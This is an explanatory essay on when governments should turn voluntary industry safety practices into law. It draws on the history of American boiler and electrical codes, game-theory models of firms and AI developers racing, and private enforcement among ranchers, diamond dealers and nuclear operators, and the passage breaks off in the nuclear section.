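# When government should enforce safety norms that industry developed itself

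## What it means to enforce an industry's own safety norm

Industries often develop safety practices before any law requires them, and often only some firms adopt them. Suppose eight companies sell the same kind of machine. Five test each new design for a dangerous fault before selling it. The other three skip the test, and their machines reach buyers sooner and cost less. A legislator must decide whether to require all eight to run the test. Engineers at the five companies have already written the procedure, and those companies already pay for the test, so the law would only make it compulsory.

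The test in this example is an industry safety norm, which is a safety practice that firms follow, or say that firms should follow, without being legally required to. Codification gives such a norm legal force, so that a public authority or a court can act against those who break it. Engineers and lawmakers have had to decide whether to codify safety norms since the age of steam. They face this decision again with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because some of these companies test their models before release much more thoroughly than others.

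### Practice, norm, standard and duty

"Everyone in the industry does this" can mean several things, and the case for a law depends on which one is meant. It may describe only a common practice, where most firms behave alike, perhaps for no shared reason. For example, most factories in a town may let their boilers go cold on Sundays because nobody works then, but no one minds if one factory keeps its boiler lit.

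A pattern of behaviour is a norm, rather than just a shared habit, when people object to departures from it. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart drew this distinction in *The Concept of Law* (1961), and Shapiro explains it in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*. When someone departs from a social rule, other members of the group criticise him and regard the criticism as legitimate. They also treat the pattern as a standard for everyone, whereas people can share a habit without noticing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* similarly defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, typically maintained by social sanctions.

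People can accept a rule without moral conviction, and Hart allowed that they may do so out of long-term self-interest, tradition or the wish to do as others do. So a company that tests its machines only because its customers expect it can still accept the norm, as long as it treats testing as something every maker ought to do. A legislator therefore learns little from counting the firms that test, and more from seeing whether competitors, engineers and customers object when a firm skips the test.

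Hart's account doesn't fully fit industries, because he thought a social rule exists only when most members of a group conform to it. That makes a practice that only about half of firms follow a doubtful case. The wider usage, which also counts practices that firms merely say one should follow, is more useful here because nobody asks government to enforce a norm that every firm already follows.

A written voluntary standard differs from a norm in that it puts the practice into a text and defines compliance, such as the required pressure, duration and margin. Companies can follow a norm without a written standard, and they may not use a standard once it is written. Signatories can also leave. Google announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then withdrew the commitment in 2025. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* uses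 this episode to show that a company faces few immediate consequences for changing its mind.

Once an industry's safety norm becomes a legal duty, a public authority or court can act against a firm that breaks it, whether or not the firm ever accepted the norm.

### How boiler rules became law

The steam boiler went through all of these stages in the United States, though not strictly in order. By 1890 the country had about 100,000 boilers in service. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, counts more than 2,000 explosions in the decade after the society's founding in 1880. That is roughly one boiler in 500 each year, and probably more, since there were fewer boilers at the start of the decade. Owners were also running boilers at higher pressures, and a typical rating rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890.

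Some of the earliest written rules for boilers came from an insurer. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, developed its "Hartford Standards" in 1888, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. A year later the manufacturers' trade association adopted them as the Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications. The insurer, now called HSB, says its standards quickly became the usual specifications for design, manufacture and maintenance. Boilers still exploded after the industry had a written voluntary standard that its own trade association had adopted. On March 10, 1905, an old backup boiler in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through three floors and the roof, and 58 people died. There was an explosion at another shoe factory, in Lynn, the following year.

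State boiler laws came next, before the private code that later became famous. A five-man Board of Boiler Rules wrote and published rules for Massachusetts in 1908. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* credits the society with creating the board, while ASME's *140 Years and Counting* credits the state. Massachusetts passed its boiler act in 1909, and ASME dates Ohio's law to 1911. That same year, the society set up a committee to write a national code, under a chairman who had served on the Massachusetts board. The code was published in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages.

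A single code was attractive partly because states had begun to set different rules. Brennan quotes an industry official of the period who had seen a boiler with twenty-two stamps for the various states with boiler laws. In December 1919 seven chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to apply the same rules everywhere. One of them, Carl Myers of Ohio, described it in 1921 as "the enforcement body of the ASME Boiler Code Committee", a description the National Board still cites. Public officials were thus enforcing a text that private engineers had written. Around the time of the code's 2001 edition, ASME reported that 49 of the 50 states had adopted parts of it by law.

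Ohio's current rule is an example of that last step. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Accepted engineering practice and approved standards* (2024) specifies which edition of the ASME code the state adopts. It makes conformity with the ASME code's technical provisions prima facie evidence of accepted engineering practice, meaning that conformity is sufficient unless someone proves otherwise.

### Why a good practice may not spread by itself

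A factory owner might not follow the Hartford Standards without a law, even if they were sensible, because he wouldn't bear all the harm from a boiler explosion. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. The owner decides which boiler to run and when to replace it, but when it explodes, he loses a building and some machinery, and other people are killed. An owner who considers only his own losses will spend less on safety than everyone affected would want, even if he calculates perfectly. Insurance narrows the gap because an insurer can charge a careless owner more, but only as far as the policy covers the damage.

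A firm's safety record also affects its rivals. One maker's accident can frighten buyers away from the whole industry, and the good record of careful makers reassures the customers of careless ones. Firms can therefore free-ride, benefiting from others' compliance without paying for their own. Wildeford describes AI development this way, as a prisoner's dilemma in which each company gains by cutting corners whatever its rivals do, although all of them would be better off if none did. The companies that cut corners move faster and spend less, which puts pressure on the careful ones to follow.

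In a coordination problem, too, some firms can comply while others don't, but each would comply if it expected enough others to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes accounts on which norms in general survive because people prefer to conform if others do and believe that others will. Early electrical wiring is a fairly pure case of a coordination problem. According to Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*, the United States had five incompatible electrical codes by 1896, which made it hard to manufacture products or train workers. Few people had anything to gain from adding another. Insurers, electricians and architects agreed on one National Electrical Code in 1897, which, as IEEE's *National electric code* notes, remains a model text with no legal force until a government adopts it.

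The two problems call for different remedies. If firms only need to know what the others will do, a common text or a public promise may be enough, and a law may be just a convenient way to announce the rule. An announcement doesn't stop free-riding, because a company that knows its rivals will test can still save money by not testing. The remedy for free-riding has to make skipping the test cost more than running it. In practice it is hard to tell which problem an industry has, because a company that intends to free-ride has as much reason to say "we would test if everyone did" as a company that means it.

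### What testing an AI model involves

For AI models, the relevant practice is pre-deployment testing, which means measuring a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before its developer releases it. A full test has several parts, and a developer can do some without the others.

Capability tests measure what a model could do in the hands of someone who wants to cause harm, or when it acts with little supervision. Testers may ask it about dangerous biology, have it try to break into a practice computer network, or compare how far people get on a hazardous task with and without its help. To bring out its best performance, they give it tools and many attempts, and they may use a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. A model that fails at a task in a half-hearted test may succeed for a more patient user, so a poor score is weak evidence of safety unless the testers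 tried hard.

The next part covers the safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. Testers try to get past these defences with different wordings or tricks, and record how much skill and time it took. Although a successful attack proves that a hole exists, testers who find none may have missed one in the time they had.

Finally, someone compares the test results with a threshold and decides whether the company should release the model, add safeguards first, or hold it back. Developers usually set thresholds in advance in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it does if a model crosses a threshold. Without this review, a developer can test carefully and then release the model regardless of the results.

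The developer can do all of this itself, with full access to the model but a commercial interest in the results. It can also hire an outside firm, which is more independent but works for a fee and sees only what the contract allows. A third option is a government body, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department, which tests models by agreement with developers. Testing or review by anyone other than the developer is called third-party evaluation.

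Legislators would find it harder to require a standard safety test for AI than for boilers, where an inspector can repeat a pressure test and expect the same reading. Around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Wildeford counted new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Each company had written its own policy, so the situation resembled American electrical wiring in 1896, which had five separate codes, more than boilers after 1915.

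### Why this is not ordinary regulation

In ordinary regulation, officials draft the rules that businesses must follow. When government enforces an industry's own norm, the industry has already done much of the drafting, which governments value. In Circular A-119, the Office of Management and Budget asks US federal agencies to use private consensus standards where they can, partly to save the government the cost of developing its own and partly to reduce the burden on those who must comply.

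The drafters, however, are among the people the rule would bind. According to ASME, Colonel Edward Meier, who proposed the boiler code in 1911, was president of both the society and a boiler company. The committee included two boiler manufacturers and a steel producer alongside professors and an insurance engineer. Such people know what a rivet can bear and which rules would burden their competitors. John Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, wrote to the society in 1914 to protest against "propaganda for state control of boiler design" and accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. Parker had his own business to protect, and nothing in ASME's account supports the charge of sabotage. But the worry behind his letter is fair wherever established firms write a rule that newcomers must obey. This danger is usually called capture, which means shaping rules to serve the regulated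 firms, or some of them, in ways that harm the public.

Existing compliance also gives the legislator evidence that a regulator with a new idea lacks. Wildeford thinks that a voluntary trial is crucial before a practice becomes law, because it shows that the rule is workable and will not backfire. That seems right about feasibility. If five companies run the test and stay in business, the test is possible and does not ruin those who run it. Their compliance is weaker evidence of what the test would cost the other three. Firms that volunteer are likely to be those for which testing is cheapest or an accident would be most embarrassing, and a small company may find the same procedure far more expensive. Compliance also does not show that the test prevents harm. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code outstanding, but does not compare it with the record of other equipment.

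### Leave it alone, support it or enforce it

*Social Norms as a Substitute for Law* (Druzin, 2016) describes the legislator's choices as a range. At one end is no regulation, in the middle is codifying what people already do and making small corrections to it, and at the other end is traditional top-down law.

Leaving the norm alone makes most sense where firms are likely to follow it without enforcement. Druzin's test is whether the same parties deal with each other repeatedly and can see how the others behave, since people who will meet again have a reason to cooperate. He adds that cooperation is then possible but not guaranteed, and that the resulting order may be unfair. The test is harder to apply to safety norms because, although frontier developers watch one another closely, a stranger harmed by a released model may never have dealt with its developer and has no future business to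 withhold. Firms are still subject to some legal pressure when government leaves the norm alone, because a court deciding whether a company was negligent will often look at what similar companies do.

A government can instead support the norm without compelling anyone. It can pay for testing facilities, publish the names of firms that test, or buy only from those firms. It can also send its own experts to the committees that write the standard. US federal policy, as ANSI summarises it, encourages this where it serves the public interest. CAISI's agreements with AI developers are also a form of support, since a developer may decline to sign one. Such support lowers the cost of complying or raises the reward, which can be enough for firms that were nearly willing to comply, but a firm that gains a lot by skipping the test will probably keep skipping it.

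Enforcement also applies to that firm. The law need not copy the norm exactly. Legislators can exempt small companies, adopt only part of the industry's text, or, as Wildeford expects in some cases, require more than the companies first volunteered. They can do this through a statute, a regulation that names a private standard, or another legal route. Under any of these, the three companies that skipped the test must run it or face a penalty, and the five that wrote it can no longer drop it when it becomes inconvenient.

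## Why some firms follow a safety norm and others do not

All eight companies in the opening example could run the test, but three do not. A small model of one company's choice helps explain why. It lets us distinguish coordination problems from free-riding and calculate how large a penalty each would need.

### One company's choice

A company that tests gets a private benefit, b, from having fewer accidents and lawsuits, cheaper insurance, and perhaps customers who will pay more for a safer product. It also pays a direct cost, c, for staff and equipment. On top of that it loses business to rivals that skip the test. Let d be the loss it would suffer if every rival skipped, and let x be the share of rivals that test. If the loss shrinks in proportion as more rivals test, the company's gain from testing rather than skipping is

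G(x) = b − c − d(1 − x).

The company tests when G(x) is above zero. The last term is zero when all its rivals test, which leaves b − c, but the company bears all of d when none of them do. The figures below are in millions of dollars and are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Companies that would test if others did

Suppose b = 6, c = 4 and d = 5. If every rival tests, a company gains 2 by testing too. If no rival does, testing leaves it 3 worse off. The company breaks even when 60% of its rivals test (x = 0.6), because the business it loses to the other 40%, 5 × 0.4, cancels the gain of 2. Above this tipping point, companies that don't test gain by starting, and below it, companies that test gain by stopping. This is a coordination problem because the industry can settle into either all companies testing or none testing, even though each company earns 2 more when all of them test.

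With five of the eight companies testing, this industry would be very close to its tipping point. Each company that tests would see four of its seven rivals (57%) testing, slightly too few to make testing worthwhile, so it would gain a little by stopping. Each company that skips testing would see five of its seven rivals (71%) testing and would gain by joining them. If one of the skippers moves first, the other two have even more reason to follow, and all eight end up testing. If one of the testers quits first, the other four have more reason to quit too.

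So a five-to-three split would last only if the companies differed. Suppose the five that test have well-known names to protect, so b is 7 for them and only 3 for the three obscure companies. Each of the five then gains about 0.9 by testing even though three rivals skip it, and each of the three would lose about 2.4 by joining, so no company changes its behavior. If b were 6 instead of 7 for the five, the three holdouts would be just enough to make them stop testing. Differences in c can also sustain a split, for example when a small company would have to hire testers whom a large one already employs.

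*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at the AI developer OpenAI, reaches the same condition by looking at what companies believe about each other. It considers two companies that each have to guess whether the other will keep investing acceptably in safety. With the numbers above, a company gains 2 if both invest and loses 3 if it invests alone. If it thinks its rival will invest with probability p, it expects 2p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.6. The tipping point is therefore also the confidence a company needs in its rival. Companies that would all like to test may not do so, only because they mistrust each other.

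### Companies that skip whatever their rivals do

If b falls to 3 and everything else stays the same, a company that tests loses 1 when all its rivals test and 6 when none do, so there is no tipping point. A company that doesn't test but profits from the good reputation its rivals' tests give the industry is free-riding.

A penalty can change a company's incentive to violate a safety norm. A company that weighs the risk of being caught will compare what it saves by violating the norm with the expected sanction, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability that an authority detects and punishes the violation. The table shows the expected sanction at which a company is indifferent between complying and violating, so the actual expected sanction must be slightly higher to deter violations.

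| Share of rivals that test | Gain from testing if b = 6 | Gain from testing if b = 3 | Expected sanction needed if b = 3 | Fine needed if b = 3 and detection is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| 60% | 0 | −3 | 3 | 15 |
| None | −3 | −6 | 6 | 30 |

The regulator's task is hardest at the start, when a company that complies still has many rivals that don't. A fine of 30 may be necessary then, though 5 would be enough later. Better detection allows smaller fines. If inspectors caught half of all violations instead of a fifth, the largest fine in the table would fall from 30 to 12. But if b is 3, the regulator can never drop the threat of fines, because even when every company complies, each would save 1 by stopping.

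When b is 6, an expected sanction a little above 3 is enough to get companies to start testing. Once more than 60% of their rivals test, companies continue for their own reasons. A law might not have to punish anyone if companies expected their rivals to obey it.

Game theorists call the coordination problem a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. They usually model free-riding as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Askell and colleagues note that any change to the payoffs that solves a Prisoner's Dilemma would also solve a Stag Hunt, but the reverse is not always true. A legislator who can't tell which problem an industry has can therefore expect a sufficient penalty to work in either case, though the industry may pay for inspections it did not need.

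The history of adoption gives some clues about which problem an industry has. If b were 6 for everyone, the three holdouts would have good reason to join once five rivals were testing. If they still skip the test after several years, it probably costs them more than it brings in, and reassurance won't change their minds. If careful companies drop the test soon after one rival does, the problem looks more like coordination. Neither clue is conclusive, because companies can be slow to act or wrong about what their rivals are doing.

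### Whether the test is worth its cost

Whether a company ought to test depends partly on h, the benefit of its test to everyone outside the company, so its reluctance to test does not show that it should. The total value of one company's test, to itself and everyone else, is b + h − c.

The competitive loss d drops out of this sum because when a careful company loses a sale, a rival makes it, so the loss and the gain cancel. Also, if a rule makes every company test, x is 1 and no company loses sales by testing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has a similar result for AI developers that compete for a commercial prize and share a risk of catastrophe. If all of them slow down equally, each keeps the same chance at the prize, so the prize does not affect what pace is best for them jointly. The risk does affect it, because each developer's haste also endangers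 the others.

The cancellation is exact only if the sale is worth the same to the customer either way. If a test delays a useful product by six months, customers lose something that no rival gains, and c should include that loss. The part of b that comes from taking rivals' customers is only a transfer, so the sum should exclude it.

With b at 3 and c at 4, whether a test benefits society overall depends on h. If h is 0.5, the sum is −0.5, and a law that forced all eight companies to test would waste 4 in total, not counting enforcement costs. If h is 10, each test gives society a net benefit of 9, and the law is worthwhile unless enforcing it is extremely expensive. The companies behave the same way in both situations, and the same fines would make them comply. So even if companies skip a test for selfish reasons, that is not evidence that government should make them run it.

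For rare disasters, h is very hard to estimate. If a test has a 1% chance of preventing a loss of 1,000, h is 10. If the chance is 0.05%, h is 0.5. Two engineers could agree about how the test works and how bad the accident would be, but still disagree about whether the law should require the test, because neither can measure that probability.

The competitive loss still matters for enforcement. If the loss d were 20 instead of 5, the fine needed when nobody else complies would rise from 30 to 105, assuming a 20% chance of detection, even though the rule's value would not change. So in a fiercely competitive industry, a norm can be well worth enforcing but very hard to enforce.

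### When buyers cannot tell who tested

Part of b comes from customers, who can reward a careful company only if they can recognise it. Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that a market can fail completely when buyers can't judge quality. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and only the owners know how good their cars are. An owner will sell for a price equal to the car's quality, and a buyer would pay one and a half times that, so every car should sell. But since buyers can't tell the cars apart, all of them have to sell at the same price. If that price is 1, only owners of cars below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who refuses to pay 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them and the price is again too high for what is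 left, so no car sells at any price.

Buyers' ignorance can weaken a safety norm without destroying the market. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge a product by the average of its group, the returns to good quality go mainly to the group and not to the seller who provided it. Suppose that in the coordination problem, with b at 6, 4 of the 6 comes from customers who will pay extra for a tested machine, but they know only how many of the eight companies test, not which ones. When one more company tests, customers will pay every company an eighth of 4, or 0.5, more, so the company that ran the test gets 0.5 and its seven rivals get 3.5 between them.

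That company's private benefit has fallen from 6 to 2.5, which is less than the test costs, so the company now always does better by skipping it. The test is still worth as much overall, because the 3.5 that now goes to rivals has only moved from b to h, and b + h − c is still 2. If all eight companies test, each is 2 better off than if none did, but each could gain another 1.5 by skipping the test while the other seven do it. Customers' ignorance has turned a coordination problem into a Prisoner's Dilemma. These companies might all vote for a law that bound them equally, because each is better off when they all test. Where the benefit goes to bystanders instead of rivals, companies have no such reason to want the law.

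AI buyers cannot easily judge how safe a system is. Askell and colleagues compare them to airline passengers, who cannot evaluate aviation software. Buyers could wait to see which systems fail, but those failures could harm them and others, and some may be irreversible. Developers may also misjudge the safety of their own systems. An overconfident developer will underestimate b and skip tests that would have paid for themselves.

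Akerlof lists several remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers avoid the seller's products in future. Both work best when the buyer is the one harmed and the product fails soon after the sale. They do less to protect people injured by products they didn't buy.

Credible disclosure can reverse the effect. The economist David Autor calls full disclosure "essentially the inverse of the lemons principle" in a 2004 lecture quoted in Athenarium's *Cars and lemons*. If the most careful company can prove what it does, buyers will think less of those that stay silent. The next most careful company then has a reason to publish too, and so on until only the worst have nothing to gain from publishing. This works only if the proof is believable and cheap enough. A company's own statement that it has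 tested thoroughly may be incomplete and hard to check.

### Racing for one prize

In models of AI development, d usually comes from the advantage of finishing first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

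How far a team cuts safety depends on the number of teams, n, the spread of capability between them, μ, and their enmity, e. Enmity is how much each team minds another's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). When μ is large, capability decides who wins, so cutting safety gains little. A team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to win, but more likely to cause a disaster if it would have won anyway. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at full safety (s = 1) when μ/(en) is 1 or more.

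When μ and the enmity e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. But if each team knows its own capability and not the others', and skill matters enough, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

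Gan estimates how much of the haste is due to the prize, in a scenario with three developers and an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Under a common limit on computing power for research, they would take 69 months. The contest for the prize explains 65% of the difference in the risk of catastrophe, and the hazard each developer imposes on the others explains the rest. If the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25%, the contest's share falls to 44%. The shares depend heavily on which of the two causes is removed first, so both figures are averages over the two orders. Gan presents the scenario as an illustration, and its inputs are assumptions.

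Some of Gan's other results suggest that safety norms have limits. When one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, which protects the industry much less than a common rule would. Requiring safety work without limiting speed also has a modest effect. If every developer had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% under the common limit on research. A law that requires every developer to test stops them from competing by skipping tests, but they can still compete in every other way.

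All this depends on a large reward for coming first. Askell and colleagues state this assumption and describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies cited in their paper find that late entrants often do better. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from speed too, have not abandoned safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have made failures expensive enough, which in the terms used here means a higher b or a large expected sanction. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, notes that existing models focus largely on winner-takes-all races, and that developers could instead share safety benchmarks or test jointly.

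### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing about teams' capabilities raises the risk of disaster. With two teams and μ and e both set to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when no team knows any team's capability. It rises to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and stays there if they also know each other's. A team that sees a close rival behind it has a reason to cut safety.

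Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that secrecy makes restraint harder. They model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If capabilities remain hidden for a while, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by abandoning restraint.

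The conclusions differ because the firms can do different things with the information. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so learning about a rival can only change how much risk they take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's moves, and a firm that expects a response has a reason to hold back. AI developers release one model after another, so their situation is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's. Still, rivals can learn from a published test result how capable a model is as well as how carefully its developer tested it, so disclosure may have both effects.

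Fudenberg and Koh also find something like a tipping point. Of the two patterns they compare, only racing is stable when the disaster risk is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. In between, the same two firms with the same payoffs may race or show restraint, depending on what each expects the other to do. The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so they would treat a disaster that killed many strangers but left them in business as a low risk, and they would race. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took social losses into account.

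There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played in pairs, choosing in each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, points out that the unsafe choice always earned players more within a round. But it also raised the risk of a later setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

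Fernández Domingos and Han had expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. However, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to push players towards it, though this effect was significant in only some of the analyses. These findings are tentative because the researchers looked for the patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, and the participants were not companies. Still, they suggest that people respond to what their rivals do even in a game designed to reward unsafe choices.

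### Blanket penalties or voluntary commitments

If skipping safety measures is sometimes harmless, penalising every case could do damage. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when this is so, using a model in which developers race for a large prize. Those that ignore safety move v times as fast but risk a setback that wipes out their winnings. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best.

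In a short race, developers do better on average if they are all careful than if they all rush, provided the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/v. For v = 1.5, that is 0.33. But copying leads them to be careful only when the probability is above 1 − 1/(3v), or 0.78. The 3 appears because two developers who make the same choice split the prize equally, but when a careful developer faces one who rushes, the one who rushes takes it all. For v = 1.5, regulation therefore helps when the probability is between 0.33 and 0.78. Above that range developers are careful anyway, and below it a ban on rushing makes them worse off.

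Legislators should not rely on the lower boundary, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' own average payoff, which leaves out h, the harm to outsiders. If each setback harmed outsiders as much as it harmed the developer, the boundary would drop from 0.33 to about 0.17, and larger harms would lower it further. In a long race, where the prize is far off, everyday earnings count for more and safe conduct often spreads without regulation.

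In the same model, a developer caught acting unsafely loses its earnings for that round. In a short race, this penalty does not change either boundary, however likely detection is, because one round's earnings are tiny compared with the prize. A fine based on a company's current revenue could fail for the same reason if the company is racing for a much larger prize.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, look for a rule that works without anyone knowing the true risk. Before a race, two developers can agree to act safely. If one breaks the agreement, the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that never agreed is free to take risks. In simulations where the risk is low, most developers don't make the agreement and move fast, whereas punishing all unsafe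 conduct makes them more cautious than is good for them. At intermediate risk, where developers need an incentive to act safely, commitments lead to more safe conduct than punishment alone, especially when punishment is not very efficient. When punishing takes a lot of resources relative to its effect, some developers promise safety and then cheat.

This is a serious argument for enforcing promises before imposing duties, but it assumes that developers bear the risks they take. If most of the harm falls on outsiders, developers will stay out of agreements exactly when the public needs them to join. The model also assumes developers can see whether a partner has kept its promises.

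Another difficulty is that Han and colleagues model commitments only between two developers and leave agreements among more than two to future work. In their model, a developer willing to commit acts safely towards a partner that has also committed and unsafely towards one that has not, so refusing to commit brings no advantage. The five careful companies in the opening example can't do this because they sell in the same market as the three holdouts. They can't sell a tested machine when competing with each other and an untested one when competing with the holdouts. If they keep their promise, each of them loses about 2.1 to the holdouts when d is 5.

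## How industries enforce their own norms, and where that stops working

The five companies that test their machines can put pressure on the three that don't, without waiting for a legislature. They can complain about the three to customers, keep them out of the trade association, or withhold a certificate that buyers look for. Insurers can charge the three more or refuse to cover them. The companies can also inspect one another and let every chief executive see how the others scored. Each of these makes skipping the test less attractive, as a legal penalty would.

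A private sanction too weak to establish a norm can still preserve one. In the model above, with b at 3 and five of the eight companies testing, each holdout would lose about 2.4 by starting to test. Suppose a certificate is worth 2 to a company and insurers charge companies that don't test an extra 0.5. Together these are just enough to persuade a holdout to test, but the certificate alone is not. Once all its rivals were testing, though, a company would save only 1 by stopping, so the certificate alone could keep it testing.

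### Gossip among ranchers

In *Of Coase and Cattle*, Ellickson (1986) studied how landowners in Shasta County, California, handled damage by stray cattle. In the "closed range" parts of the county, a rancher was liable for any damage his cattle did on other people's land. In "open range", which covered most of the county, he usually wasn't. Ellickson found that this legal difference didn't affect how neighbours settled disputes. Almost everyone believed that an owner should control his animals, whatever the law required. In most years nobody in the county filed a lawsuit over trespassing livestock.

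Neighbours ignored small losses and telephoned the owner to collect his animal. If it kept happening, they gossiped about the owner. If gossip failed, a victim might herd the cattle somewhere inconvenient or threaten to shoot them, and Ellickson learned of two people who had done so, although it was a crime. Complaining to officials and claiming money were more serious steps, and hiring a lawyer was the most serious.

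Gossip usually worked because neighbours also depended on each other for water, fence repairs and the volunteer fire department, and expected to do so for years. One man lost hay worth $300 to $500 to the cattle of a large rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. The man turned down an offer of replacement hay, partly because he thought he would have more influence over Ellis if Ellis owed him something.

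But Frank Ellis cared little about his reputation. His neighbours complained to the Cattlemen's Association, hoping he would at least value other ranchers' opinions, but that didn't work either. A county supervisor then told him to build three miles of fence, or he would support closing the range there, which would make Ellis liable for the damage. Another neighbour sued Ellis and settled for $400.

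*Norms and Law* (Richman, 2012) presents Shasta County as a place where neither the law nor the prospect of legal action kept order, which describes the ordinary ranchers better than the dispute with Frank Ellis. A former supervisor told Ellickson that he used to gather the ranchers in an area and advise them to pressure an offender or risk a closure that would affect them all. In those cases, ranchers had a reason to discipline their neighbour because an official might otherwise change the law.

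### Fines and expulsion among diamond dealers

Diamond dealers have a more formal system. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) describes the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which then had 2,000 members. Members had to agree to take disputes with each other to the club's arbitrators instead of a court. A committee could fine a member up to $1,000 or exclude him from the trading hall for up to 20 days. The arbitrators could impose much heavier penalties, and once ordered a dealer who had falsely accused another of theft to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity.

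The club kept a judgment secret if the loser paid promptly. If he didn't pay within ten working days, the club posted his photograph on its premises and told the other diamond exchanges in its 20-member world federation. It could also suspend or expel him. Members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States, so a dealer who lost access to the club would find it harder to get stones.

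Bernstein uses the term "reputation bond" for what a dealer would lose by breaking his word, which is roughly the profit from all the future deals that others would then refuse him. She uses a model by the economist Robert Sugden to explain why this can keep dealers honest. For example, suppose a dealer loses 2 by keeping a promise and gains 5 when a partner keeps one. If he cheats, he saves 2 today, but if they deal again, his partner will cheat him and he will miss out on the 5. He does better by keeping his word if the chance that they will deal again is above 2/5, or 40%.

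The club had less power over Martin Rapaport, whose list of diamond prices other dealers wanted. It expelled him, officially for making statements to the press that cast the trade in a bad light, but Bernstein says the real reason was that he published the list. He challenged the expulsion in court, settled, and later became one of the club's arbitrators, and his list became an established part of the international trade. Bernstein thinks the trade's norms work only when they capture information that the market values, and that its private system can survive only while members find it in their interest.

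That interest can also fade. Richman's later work on the same trade, *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, describes how dealers have come to trust each other less and have lost confidence in their own arbitration.

### Why safety is harder to enforce privately

Ranchers and diamond dealers both expect to deal with the same people again, and both usually learn who has broken a rule. Members need to hear about violations and be able to act on them, which is easier in a small group but possible in a larger one. A group of 2,000 diamond dealers managed it because gossip travelled quickly through the exchanges. The world federation was also considering a computer database of arbitration judgments.

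In both groups, a violation also usually hurts another member, who has a reason to complain. The farmer knows his corn is gone, and the dealer knows he hasn't been paid. When a company skips a safety test, often no one is hurt for years. Its rivals may not know it skipped the test, and the eventual victims may be outsiders. A private system for enforcing safety therefore needs inspectors who look for violations before they cause harm, and members who would lose something if they ignored what the inspectors found.

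Members may have that second motive if one company's accident would damage the whole industry. The nuclear and chemical industries both had this motive but built very different programmes.

### Nuclear operators inspect each other

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A panel set up by President Carter had recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The industry's *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* proposed common benchmarks for running plants and independent evaluations of them. Rees chose the title *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all the companies, so each company's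 future depended on the worst operator.

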